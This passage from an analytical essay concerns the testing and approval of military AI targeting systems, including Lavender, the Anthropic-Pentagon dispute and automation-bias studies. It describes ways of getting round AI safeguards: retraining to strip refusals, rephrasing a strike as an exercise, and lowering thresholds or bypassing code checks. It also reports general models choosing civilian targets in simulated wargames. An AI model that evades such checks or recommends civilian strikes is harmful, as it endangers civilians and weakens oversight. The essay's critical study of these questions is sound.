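The bill's wording also leaves open which errors count. Suppose analysts check 1,000 buildings, missing 40 depots and wrongly flagging 10 civilian buildings, while the program misses 10 depots and wrongly flags 40 civilian buildings. Each makes 50 errors, so the program is no worse by total errors, but it flags four times as many civilian buildings. "Commander intent" doesn't resolve this, since a commander presumably wants neither mistake. To protect civilians, a test would have to count false positives separately and require that the program make no more of them than the analysts.

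A program could also pass because the test was too small to show that it is worse than the analysts. Suppose analysts make 10 errors in 200 cases and the program makes 16. Chance would often produce a gap of that size, so the testers would report no significant difference, and an eager official could take this as proof that the program is no worse. But the program could still be making nearly eight more errors per hundred cases than the analysts, given the same result. Approval should instead require evidence that the program is no worse than the analysts by more than a stated margin. If both have a true error rate of 5 per cent, testers would need about 5,900 cases for each to show with reasonable reliability that the program is at most one percentage point worse. The bill states no margin or sample size.

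Comparing a system with people is still useful. People make mistakes too, and refusing a program that makes half as many false identifications as the analysts it would replace could lead to more deaths. But the comparison needs to be with a particular group of people doing a particular job, and few existing records seem good enough for that.

### Why results may not hold in the field

Maven's early record shows that whether a system seems good enough depends heavily on where and in what conditions it is tested. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building a week into the first combat trials. In the early tank tests, Maven had a success rate of 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for analysts, and its rate halved in snow. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book about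 Maven, models with success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. The algorithms also had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

Image recognition has improved a great deal since these figures were produced, so 60 per cent is no guide to what Maven can do today. A current error rate doesn't appear to be public, and the newer figures mostly concern speed, which doesn't show whether detections are correct. Defense One (2025) reported that in May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said the delay between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80 per cent. He attributed this partly to better models.

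Cases in the field can differ from those in training and testing, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on many landscapes, though sensible, may not be enough. Its example is a weapon trained on varied terrain but tested only in temperate Europe. Test scores would rise as engineers adjusted the model after each bad result, but the adjustments would gradually fit it to Europe. The weapon could then fail in the tropics even though its training data included them.

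Sensors and lighting change too. The Lieber Institute notes that facial recognition is more likely to produce false matches when images are taken in uncontrolled settings with poor light, movement and awkward angles, as they often are in Gaza. A laboratory test on passport-style photographs would be a poor measure of the false-match rate in those conditions.

Unlike snow, an enemy also responds to the software. If fighters work out that trucks unloading at night attract attention, they can unload by day or send empty trucks to a food store. A test on last year's footage can't measure how the program handles tricks that nobody had a reason to try then. Testers should hire people to play the enemy, but the result will hold only for the deceptions those people thought of.

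Tests can also mislead if the answers used to score a program are wrong. Testers call these answers, which are treated as confirmed facts, the ground truth. For the warehouse program, they are buildings that earlier analysts labelled as depots. If the analysts mislabelled some of them, a program that repeated their mistakes would get full marks. Strikes don't reliably correct the labels, because a burned-down building may leave little evidence of what it held, and nobody follows up the buildings that the program ignored.

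Finally, a program's errors tend to occur in clusters. If a type of roof misleads it, it will probably misread every building with that roof in a district, all within hours. Analysts share some blind spots too, but forty analysts are less likely than forty copies of a program to all make the same mistake. Two systems with an average error rate of 2 per cent can therefore carry very different risks, because one might make scattered mistakes all year while the other makes almost none until it wrongly nominates half the buildings in a town as targets.

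### Protected emblems

Some of the worst errors involve objects so rare that misidentifying them hardly affects overall accuracy. If ten of 10,000 test objects are ambulances and the program flags all ten as military vehicles, its accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point.

*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a 2026 Just Security article, says the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It argues that the red cross, red crescent and red crystal seem to be either missing from military training data or treated as background in it. Aid convoys are also easy to mistake for military ones because aid workers travel in columns, sometimes in armoured vehicles, use a lot of radio equipment and keep their supplies in guarded compounds.

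The article's examples are weaker than its proposal. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into a car, along with nine other people. In November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters in Lebanon in similar circumstances. The article suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have identified the cars as targets, but human observers can also mistake water jugs for explosives, and the article acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how the targets were selected.

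The article's proposal doesn't depend on those cases. The Pentagon's testers would run pass/fail tests in which a protected emblem is present and the algorithm must not recommend a strike. An enemy could violate the law of war by painting a red cross on an arms truck. The software could then refer the truck to a person instead of ruling it out as a target, so a few false emblems would cause little more than delay.

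A credible test would need varied examples more than a large number of them. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers would want about 300 independent examples, including emblems that are faded, half hidden, under snow or at a bad angle, and the logos of aid groups that work locally. This would still test only what is visible to a camera. A program that works from phone records won't detect a red crescent, and the food store in the warehouse case never had an emblem.

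### Lavender

The fullest account of an army approving a targeting system on the basis of a sample check concerns Lavender, though the Israeli military denies the account. Yuval Abraham reported it in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the Gaza war spoke to him anonymously.

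They said Lavender's ratings measured how closely each person resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggested signs such a system could use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

At first Lavender was an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists wholesale, without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why the program had marked someone. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, because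 the armed groups have no women. B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

If a tenth of those were errors, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. That is fewer than two in a thousand of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so an engineer could have said the program was right about more than 99.8 per cent of civilians.

The sample was probably large enough. If the staff checked 300 names and 270 were correct, the true share of mistakes, allowing for sampling error, would be between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people on the full list. Checking 3,000 names would have narrowed that range without making the figure any more acceptable. Based on the account, there were worse problems with what the staff measured and what the army then did with the result.

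The checks on Lavender measured affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed its police and civil defence workers. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. A check that counted a policeman as a correct identification would have understated the number of civilians on the list. The share of people on the list whom the army could not lawfully attack may therefore have been well above 10 per cent.

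The 90 per cent figure also did not apply to every list. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short, and that a broader definition of an operative brought in civil defence staff and police. Each threshold has its own error rate, so the sample's rate was valid only for the threshold the staff had checked. The figure also became less reliable over time. B. attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to phones that a target had given to a son, a brother or a stranger, and families on the move often lose and swap phones.

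Most important, the army reportedly changed what the ratings were for. A list that is 90 per cent right may be useful to analysts who will investigate each name, but its errors matter much more when officers treat the name as an order, as the sources said they did. The approval covered strikes, although the sample had tested only the accuracy of the list.

B. defended the method and trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief and anger do distort judgement. An army could have tested B.'s claim by giving the same files to the program and to analysts and comparing their false positives, but none of Abraham's sources mentions such a comparison. Another officer argued that junior militants weren't worth the time it takes to verify a target, which doesn't address the machine's accuracy.

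### What the Israeli military denies, and what came out later

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement last updated on 19 October 2026 (IDF, 2024), they call it "completely false" that their systems select targets autonomously or that they use the systems to strike in breach of international law. They say Lavender is a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and that a person's inclusion in it can't be the sole basis for an attack. They also say a trained analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In their reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

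The two sides disagree less about the scale of target production than about whether anyone properly examined the targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF don't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers.

Later evidence supports part of Abraham's account. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The group believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. If so, the reply to the Guardian is hard to accept as it stands. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy reportedly does.

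The presentation describes a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. The engineers start with some people whom they regard as confirmed militants, and the program searches a much larger population, about whom they have confirmed nothing, for people who resemble the first group. The method is standard and can find real patterns, so Human Rights Watch goes a little far in saying that it relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". But without a group of people known to be civilians, nobody can directly measure how often the program marks civilians.

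Human Rights Watch couldn't document when or where the military used these tools, or what other intelligence its officers combined with them, and its analysis doesn't confirm the sample check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems. The updated IDF statement gives no error rate, sample or threshold. The European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) still listed a high tolerance for model error and a lack of assessments after strikes among the concerns about these systems.

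Abraham's sources also contradict each other on timing. The army reportedly approved the wholesale use of the lists about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, but another source said that the lists grew some weeks later to include everyone whom Lavender had marked. The approval may have governed a very large number of strikes or rather few, depending on who is right. Either way, 37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number attacked.

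Even less is known about the accuracy of Habsora, the system that suggests buildings to attack. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same learning technique as Lavender. According to official figures that Nadibaidze and colleagues cite, the Israeli military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, and a colonel said AI had for the first time helped it find new targets faster than it could attack them. Neither the IDF statement nor Human Rights Watch gives an error rate for Habsora.

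### Approving a task, a place and a period

If the Lavender account is accurate, a better approval would have recorded what the sample covered and allowed nothing beyond it. Analysts could have used the list for leads, at the threshold the staff had checked, while the phone data stayed reasonably fresh. Using the list to authorise strikes, or lowering the threshold, would have needed a new test.

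The same approach would work for the warehouse program. A ministry could let analysts use it to suggest possible ammunition depots in one province, with one type of drone camera and a cut-off of 0.90, until the end of June. Before allowing this, testers would pick 300 of the program's flags in that province at random, each at a different site, and investigate them with sources that the program doesn't use. If the ministry wants 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the flags are wrong, it can accept at most eight mistakes. A program whose flags are wrong exactly 5 per cent of the time would make about fifteen. Missed depots and protected emblems would need separate tests.

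That is a lot of investigation, and some of it will be impossible in the middle of a war. The staff may be able to establish what 80 of the buildings contain but not the other 220. In that case the honest course is to approve a narrower use, such as letting the program sort footage for analysts to watch but not nominate buildings.

Some official schemes already contain parts of this. Slotkin's bill would limit each waiver to a year and require the Pentagon to report the time and area of intended use. It would also require a new notice if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures changed substantially. Just Security's article on emblems proposes that the commander of each theatre confirm, before deployment, that testers have validated the system for the aid groups and civilian conditions there. Either approach could apply to advisory software.

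The NGA accredits individual AI models. MeriTalk reports that the agency has formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", which describes a model and its evaluation, and that it had accredited two models by late 2025. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), the agency invited companies in May 2026 to put their image-recognition models through a 90-day accreditation process, and buyers would regard accredited models as vetted for operational use. Such a broad label is risky unless the card also gives the terrain, the season and the error rates. For example, a model tested only on summer images hasn't been shown to recognise anything under snow.

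## Can the supplier or the software itself enforce a prohibition?

A supplier can forbid some uses of its software, but once the software runs on military networks, the supplier usually can't detect or stop a violation. Software can block a forbidden output only if someone has trained the model to refuse it or written the rule as code, and both the model and the code can be changed.

Suppose the ministry approves the warehouse program for one province, with a cut-off of 0.90, until the end of June. Military orders would normally require the analysts to stay within those limits. A ban can also be written into the supplier's contract, trained into the model, or built into ordinary code that checks the model's output.

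### Contracts, refusals and checks

Many AI companies have a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do with a model. The company writes the policy and can loosen it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta quietly removed their bans on military use, starting in 2024.

A supplier can have difficulty detecting a breach of its usage policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, can't read the military's prompts. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool can't block anything. The court calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would probably hear of a breach from a contractor, a journalist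 or a whistleblower, if at all.

A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. Engineers train the model on examples of requests it should decline, and the tendency carries over imperfectly to requests outside those examples. The supplier can change it by training a new version, as can a customer who holds the model's parameters and retrains them. Scale AI, a defence contractor, retrained Meta's Llama 3 in this way for military planning. Users notice an unwanted refusal at once because they get no answer, but when a model fails to refuse, the result looks like any other output. The program that scored the warehouse has no refusals because it only turns data into a number.

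A fixed check is code that screens the model's nominations before they reach the target list. It might compare each nomination with the no-strike list and block any building within 250 metres of an entry, whatever the model's score. An inspector can read the code and predict what it will do. But whoever runs the platform can change it, for instance by shrinking the radius so that a warehouse near a listed clinic is no longer blocked.

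| Where the ban sits | Who can change it | How somebody would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or usage policy | The supplier and the customer, by agreement | A contractor, whistleblower or journalist reports it |
| Trained refusal | The supplier, or a customer able to retrain the model | A tester or user sees the model comply with a forbidden request |
| Fixed check | Whoever runs the platform | An auditor reads the logs and compares versions of the code |

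### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The best-documented test of a contractual ban is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first the Pentagon didn't treat those bans as a security risk. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

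In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

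Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

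Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. In an earlier opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never applied the designation to a domestic company before.

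Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal determination. The next day, 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's contract

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to put its models on classified military networks. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, reports that OpenAI said the deal barred domestic mass surveillance and required human oversight of any use of force, and that Anthropic had the same red lines.

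The quoted wording is narrower. OpenAI's system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing where none of these requires it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy doesn't require a person to control each shot, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

Dorsey and colleagues see OpenAI's success as a sign that the fight with Anthropic was more about politics and leverage than the safeguards. Politics clearly played a part, given the language Trump and Hegseth used. But the contracts also seem to have differed in substance. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the Pentagon's policy changed, whereas the quoted clause lets the Pentagon set the limit.

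### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had made separate designations under two statutes, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence of such a risk and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. The ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

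The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), because the second statute, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions are no defence, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

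The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In the passage Reason reproduces in *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges pointed out that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept expanding its business with the company. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's wording points to different threats.

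On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Unless the full court rehears the case and reverses the panel, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them.

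If the ruling stands, a supplier that insists on a ban risks more than losing one sale. Nobody disputes the argument by Anthropic's lawyers that the Pentagon could have declined to buy Claude. But the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of the model. Few suppliers will want to test the limits of that reasoning, so contractual bans will probably survive only where the Pentagon is willing to accept them.

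### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't do either. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and the company has no way to access it or shut it down. Changing the model's behaviour requires training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

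The D.C. majority replied that the Pentagon won't use the same version forever, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic decides how to train the next version.

Both descriptions are technically sound. Anthropic couldn't have stopped a strike already under way, but it could have built a new refusal into a later version. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a refusal that users encounter every day but might miss one that appears only in rare circumstances.

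The same is true of any company that trains its own models. Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic differed in that it had told the Pentagon which uses it objected to. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". This is a reason to test each new version on the disputed tasks and keep the old version available, but a weaker reason to think the company would deliberately sabotage an operation.

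### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is about democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss a software company's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold important technology or put conditions on it is an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm.

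Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's bans. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because a commander under rocket fire can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

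Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows what its product can't reliably do. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A company can similarly certify a missile only down to minus 20 degrees without trying to control the army's decisions. Anthropic also said that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. A buyer shouldn't assume that a product works for a purpose nobody has tested, although the lack of testing doesn't prove that Claude would fail.

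This argument supports the ban on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. Anthropic's worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended is about reliability. But Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. That may well be true, but legislators normally decide what to do about it. Several of the 2026 bills in Congress contain similar bans. If Congress passed them, the Pentagon could no longer object that a private company was making the rules.

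"All lawful uses" is also a looser standard than it sounds, because the law sets no limit on error rates and even a very inaccurate targeting program could meet it. Dorsey and colleagues object that the executive would decide what is lawful and so judge its own compliance. They don't want companies to decide either. In their view, a supplier's limits can be an extra precaution but can't replace a state's legal review. They also point out that Anthropic's case depends on how reliable the models are now, so it would weaken as they improved.

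### What the two bans didn't cover

Anthropic's two bans would still have allowed most target recommendation, even if the Pentagon had accepted both. An analyst could have asked Claude to combine the drone footage, the intercepted call and the informant's report, and to draft the case for striking the warehouse. A person would still have approved the strike, so it wouldn't have been autonomous warfare, and the people inside weren't Americans under surveillance.

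Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. Dorsey and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Claude played a role in the strikes on Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The dispute drew a lot of attention to military AI, but neither side proposed a limit on how often a targeting recommendation could be wrong.

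### Why refusal is a blunt tool

A supplier could try to fill this gap by training a model to refuse unlawful targeting requests, but lawful and unlawful requests often look identical. An analyst might ask which aircraft could destroy the warehouse by ten the next morning, and the wording would be the same whether or not the building held rockets. Without the business register, the model can't tell the two cases apart.

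Suppose a targeting cell makes 1,000 such requests, and 20 of them concern mislabelled civilian buildings. If nothing in the requests distinguishes those 20, a model that refuses one request in ten will refuse about two of them, along with about 98 lawful ones.

Engineers could instead train the model to refuse anything that might contribute to a death. Such a model would be useless for much lawful military work. It might also refuse to estimate how many people in the flats each bomb would kill, so the commander might not learn that a small bomb at mid-morning is much safer for the residents. Users can also get around refusals, for instance by calling the strike an exercise or by asking about the building and the aircraft separately.

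Refusals already cause problems in civilian work. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. An air crew can't wait for a fix the way a health agency usually can, and the D.C. majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

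### Simulated crises

Models can also fail to refuse when they should. Drinkall tested this with three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models acted for rival nations and chose from a catalogue of actions over many turns.

Drinkall measured how often the models chose civilian targets and how often they chose dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military, such as power stations. Drinkall also measured the average and the highest number of simulated civilian deaths that a model accepted, and based these last two measures on casualty thresholds that armies have used.

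All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's 0.90. It also accepted more harm, with an average casualty value of 28.4 against Gemini's 17.6. Across the experiment, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that testing a model one question at a time would miss.

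These results don't show how often a military system would recommend a civilian target. The models were playing a game in which they could order strikes themselves, with no analyst or commander to reject a choice. Drinkall tested the versions sold to the public and doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The tested models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and current models might do much better or fail in different ways. A ministry would have to repeat the exercise on the version it plans to field.

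In the experiment, a supplier's general safety training didn't reliably keep these models from choosing civilian targets, even when the target's status was known. The models also differed greatly, so a ministry has reason to compare them before buying one.

### What fixed checks can do

Drinkall had already classified the possible targets in the simulations, so a fixed check of a few lines of code could have removed every civilian target from the menu. In a real war, the classification may be wrong, as it was for the warehouse.

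Fixed checks are better at enforcing the terms of an approval. Code can reject a nomination from outside the approved province, below the cut-off or after the deadline. The cut-off would have blocked the warehouse's nomination without anyone needing to know that it held food.

The check works only if every nomination has to pass through it. An analyst who can copy the coordinates into another program by hand can avoid it. The settings also need protection, because a cell that runs short of targets has a reason to lower the cut-off, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender. The office that approved the program could keep control of those settings and receive its own copy of the log, so that the people who want more targets can't quietly change the rule.

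Code can also require an analyst to name a second source before the nomination goes forward, but it cannot confirm that the analyst has read the source or thought about whether it supports the strike.

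## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Human reviewers probably catch some of a targeting system's mistakes, but no armed force appears to have published how many. Researchers have tested the simpler question of whether people follow a computer's advice when it is wrong. In the test closest to targeting, future American officers followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. But they could compare a picture with a guide, whereas the analyst reviewing the warehouse couldn't see inside the crates.

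### Why the rules rely on a person

A human reviewer can think to check things that nobody put into the software. For example, an analyst who wondered who owned a building in a river town could find out in minutes that it belonged to a farmers' co-operative, which no ministry's rules would mention. The law of war also places its duties on people, so every strike needs someone who can carry out those duties.

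According to Just Security, most of the 2026 Senate bills treat human judgement as the main safeguard, although none fully defines "meaningful human control". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, also said in a video about the Iran war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

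A commander who only presses "confirm" still keeps the promise of human approval. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues from the reported Israeli practice that such systems can constrain or even exclude human involvement in decisions the law assigns to people. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

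### What a reviewer needs

To be a real check on the software, a reviewer needs time, evidence the software hasn't already used, enough competence to judge both that evidence and the software's output, and the freedom to refuse. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 panel in The Hague where Neil Davison, an adviser at the Red Cross, raised versions of the first three.

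The time a reviewer needs depends on the target. Confirming that a clear picture shows a tank may take seconds, while finding out what a warehouse holds may take an hour.

Independent evidence is harder to get than it seems. An analyst who watches the same footage, with the program's boxes around the crates, will tend to see what the program found. The informant's old report isn't independent either, because the program had already combined it with the footage. An analyst who cites the report as confirmation counts it twice.

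A competent reviewer knows which mistakes the program tends to make, such as confusing arms depots with food wholesalers. Explanations from the software can help with this. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies how soldiers work with machines, told the panel that these explanations have to be brief, because a reviewer who gets too much information won't have time to consider it.

Analysts' freedom to reject a target depends partly on who gets blamed for mistakes. If an analyst rejects a warehouse as a target and rockets from it later hit a town, the mistake will be widely known. If the analyst approves it and it held food, possibly nobody will find out, because armies seldom check. An analyst who wants to stay out of trouble has a reason to approve, even if no commander pressures them. A force could weaken that incentive by auditing approvals as often as refusals and by not judging analysts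 on how many targets they produce.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's output when there is good reason to rely on it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft with some features hidden.

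In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it and how much they had used it. The modelled rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

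If that is right, a one-day course on AI might make an analyst more credulous than no course at all, but the evidence is fairly thin. The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures reliance on the machine, not error. It also compares different people and doesn't follow anyone through a course. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both quiz questions about AI, so there were few real experts.

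Many participants also had good reason to take advice. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, while random guessing would average 2.5. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer in over 25 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every practice round right.

### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They offered the 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course a tiny amount of course credit to take part, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

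The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide to its wings and tail.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
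| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. Their margins of error don't overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and West Point's teaching on AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. Their model provides little support for the teaching explanation, since a participant's background in AI had no detectable effect once the model allowed for which group they were in. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, so they could see when the advice was wrong and reject it without any special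 attitude towards machines. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were at an American academy and took part in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries and dated from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use.

The cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). This suggests that officers would use honest information about a system's test record. They might be equally receptive to a supplier's exaggerations, because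 the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the other.

### Too little trust

On the face of it, both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets did no better than the public. I would give little weight to the 44 and 45 per cent figures because of how the study seems to have counted rounds.

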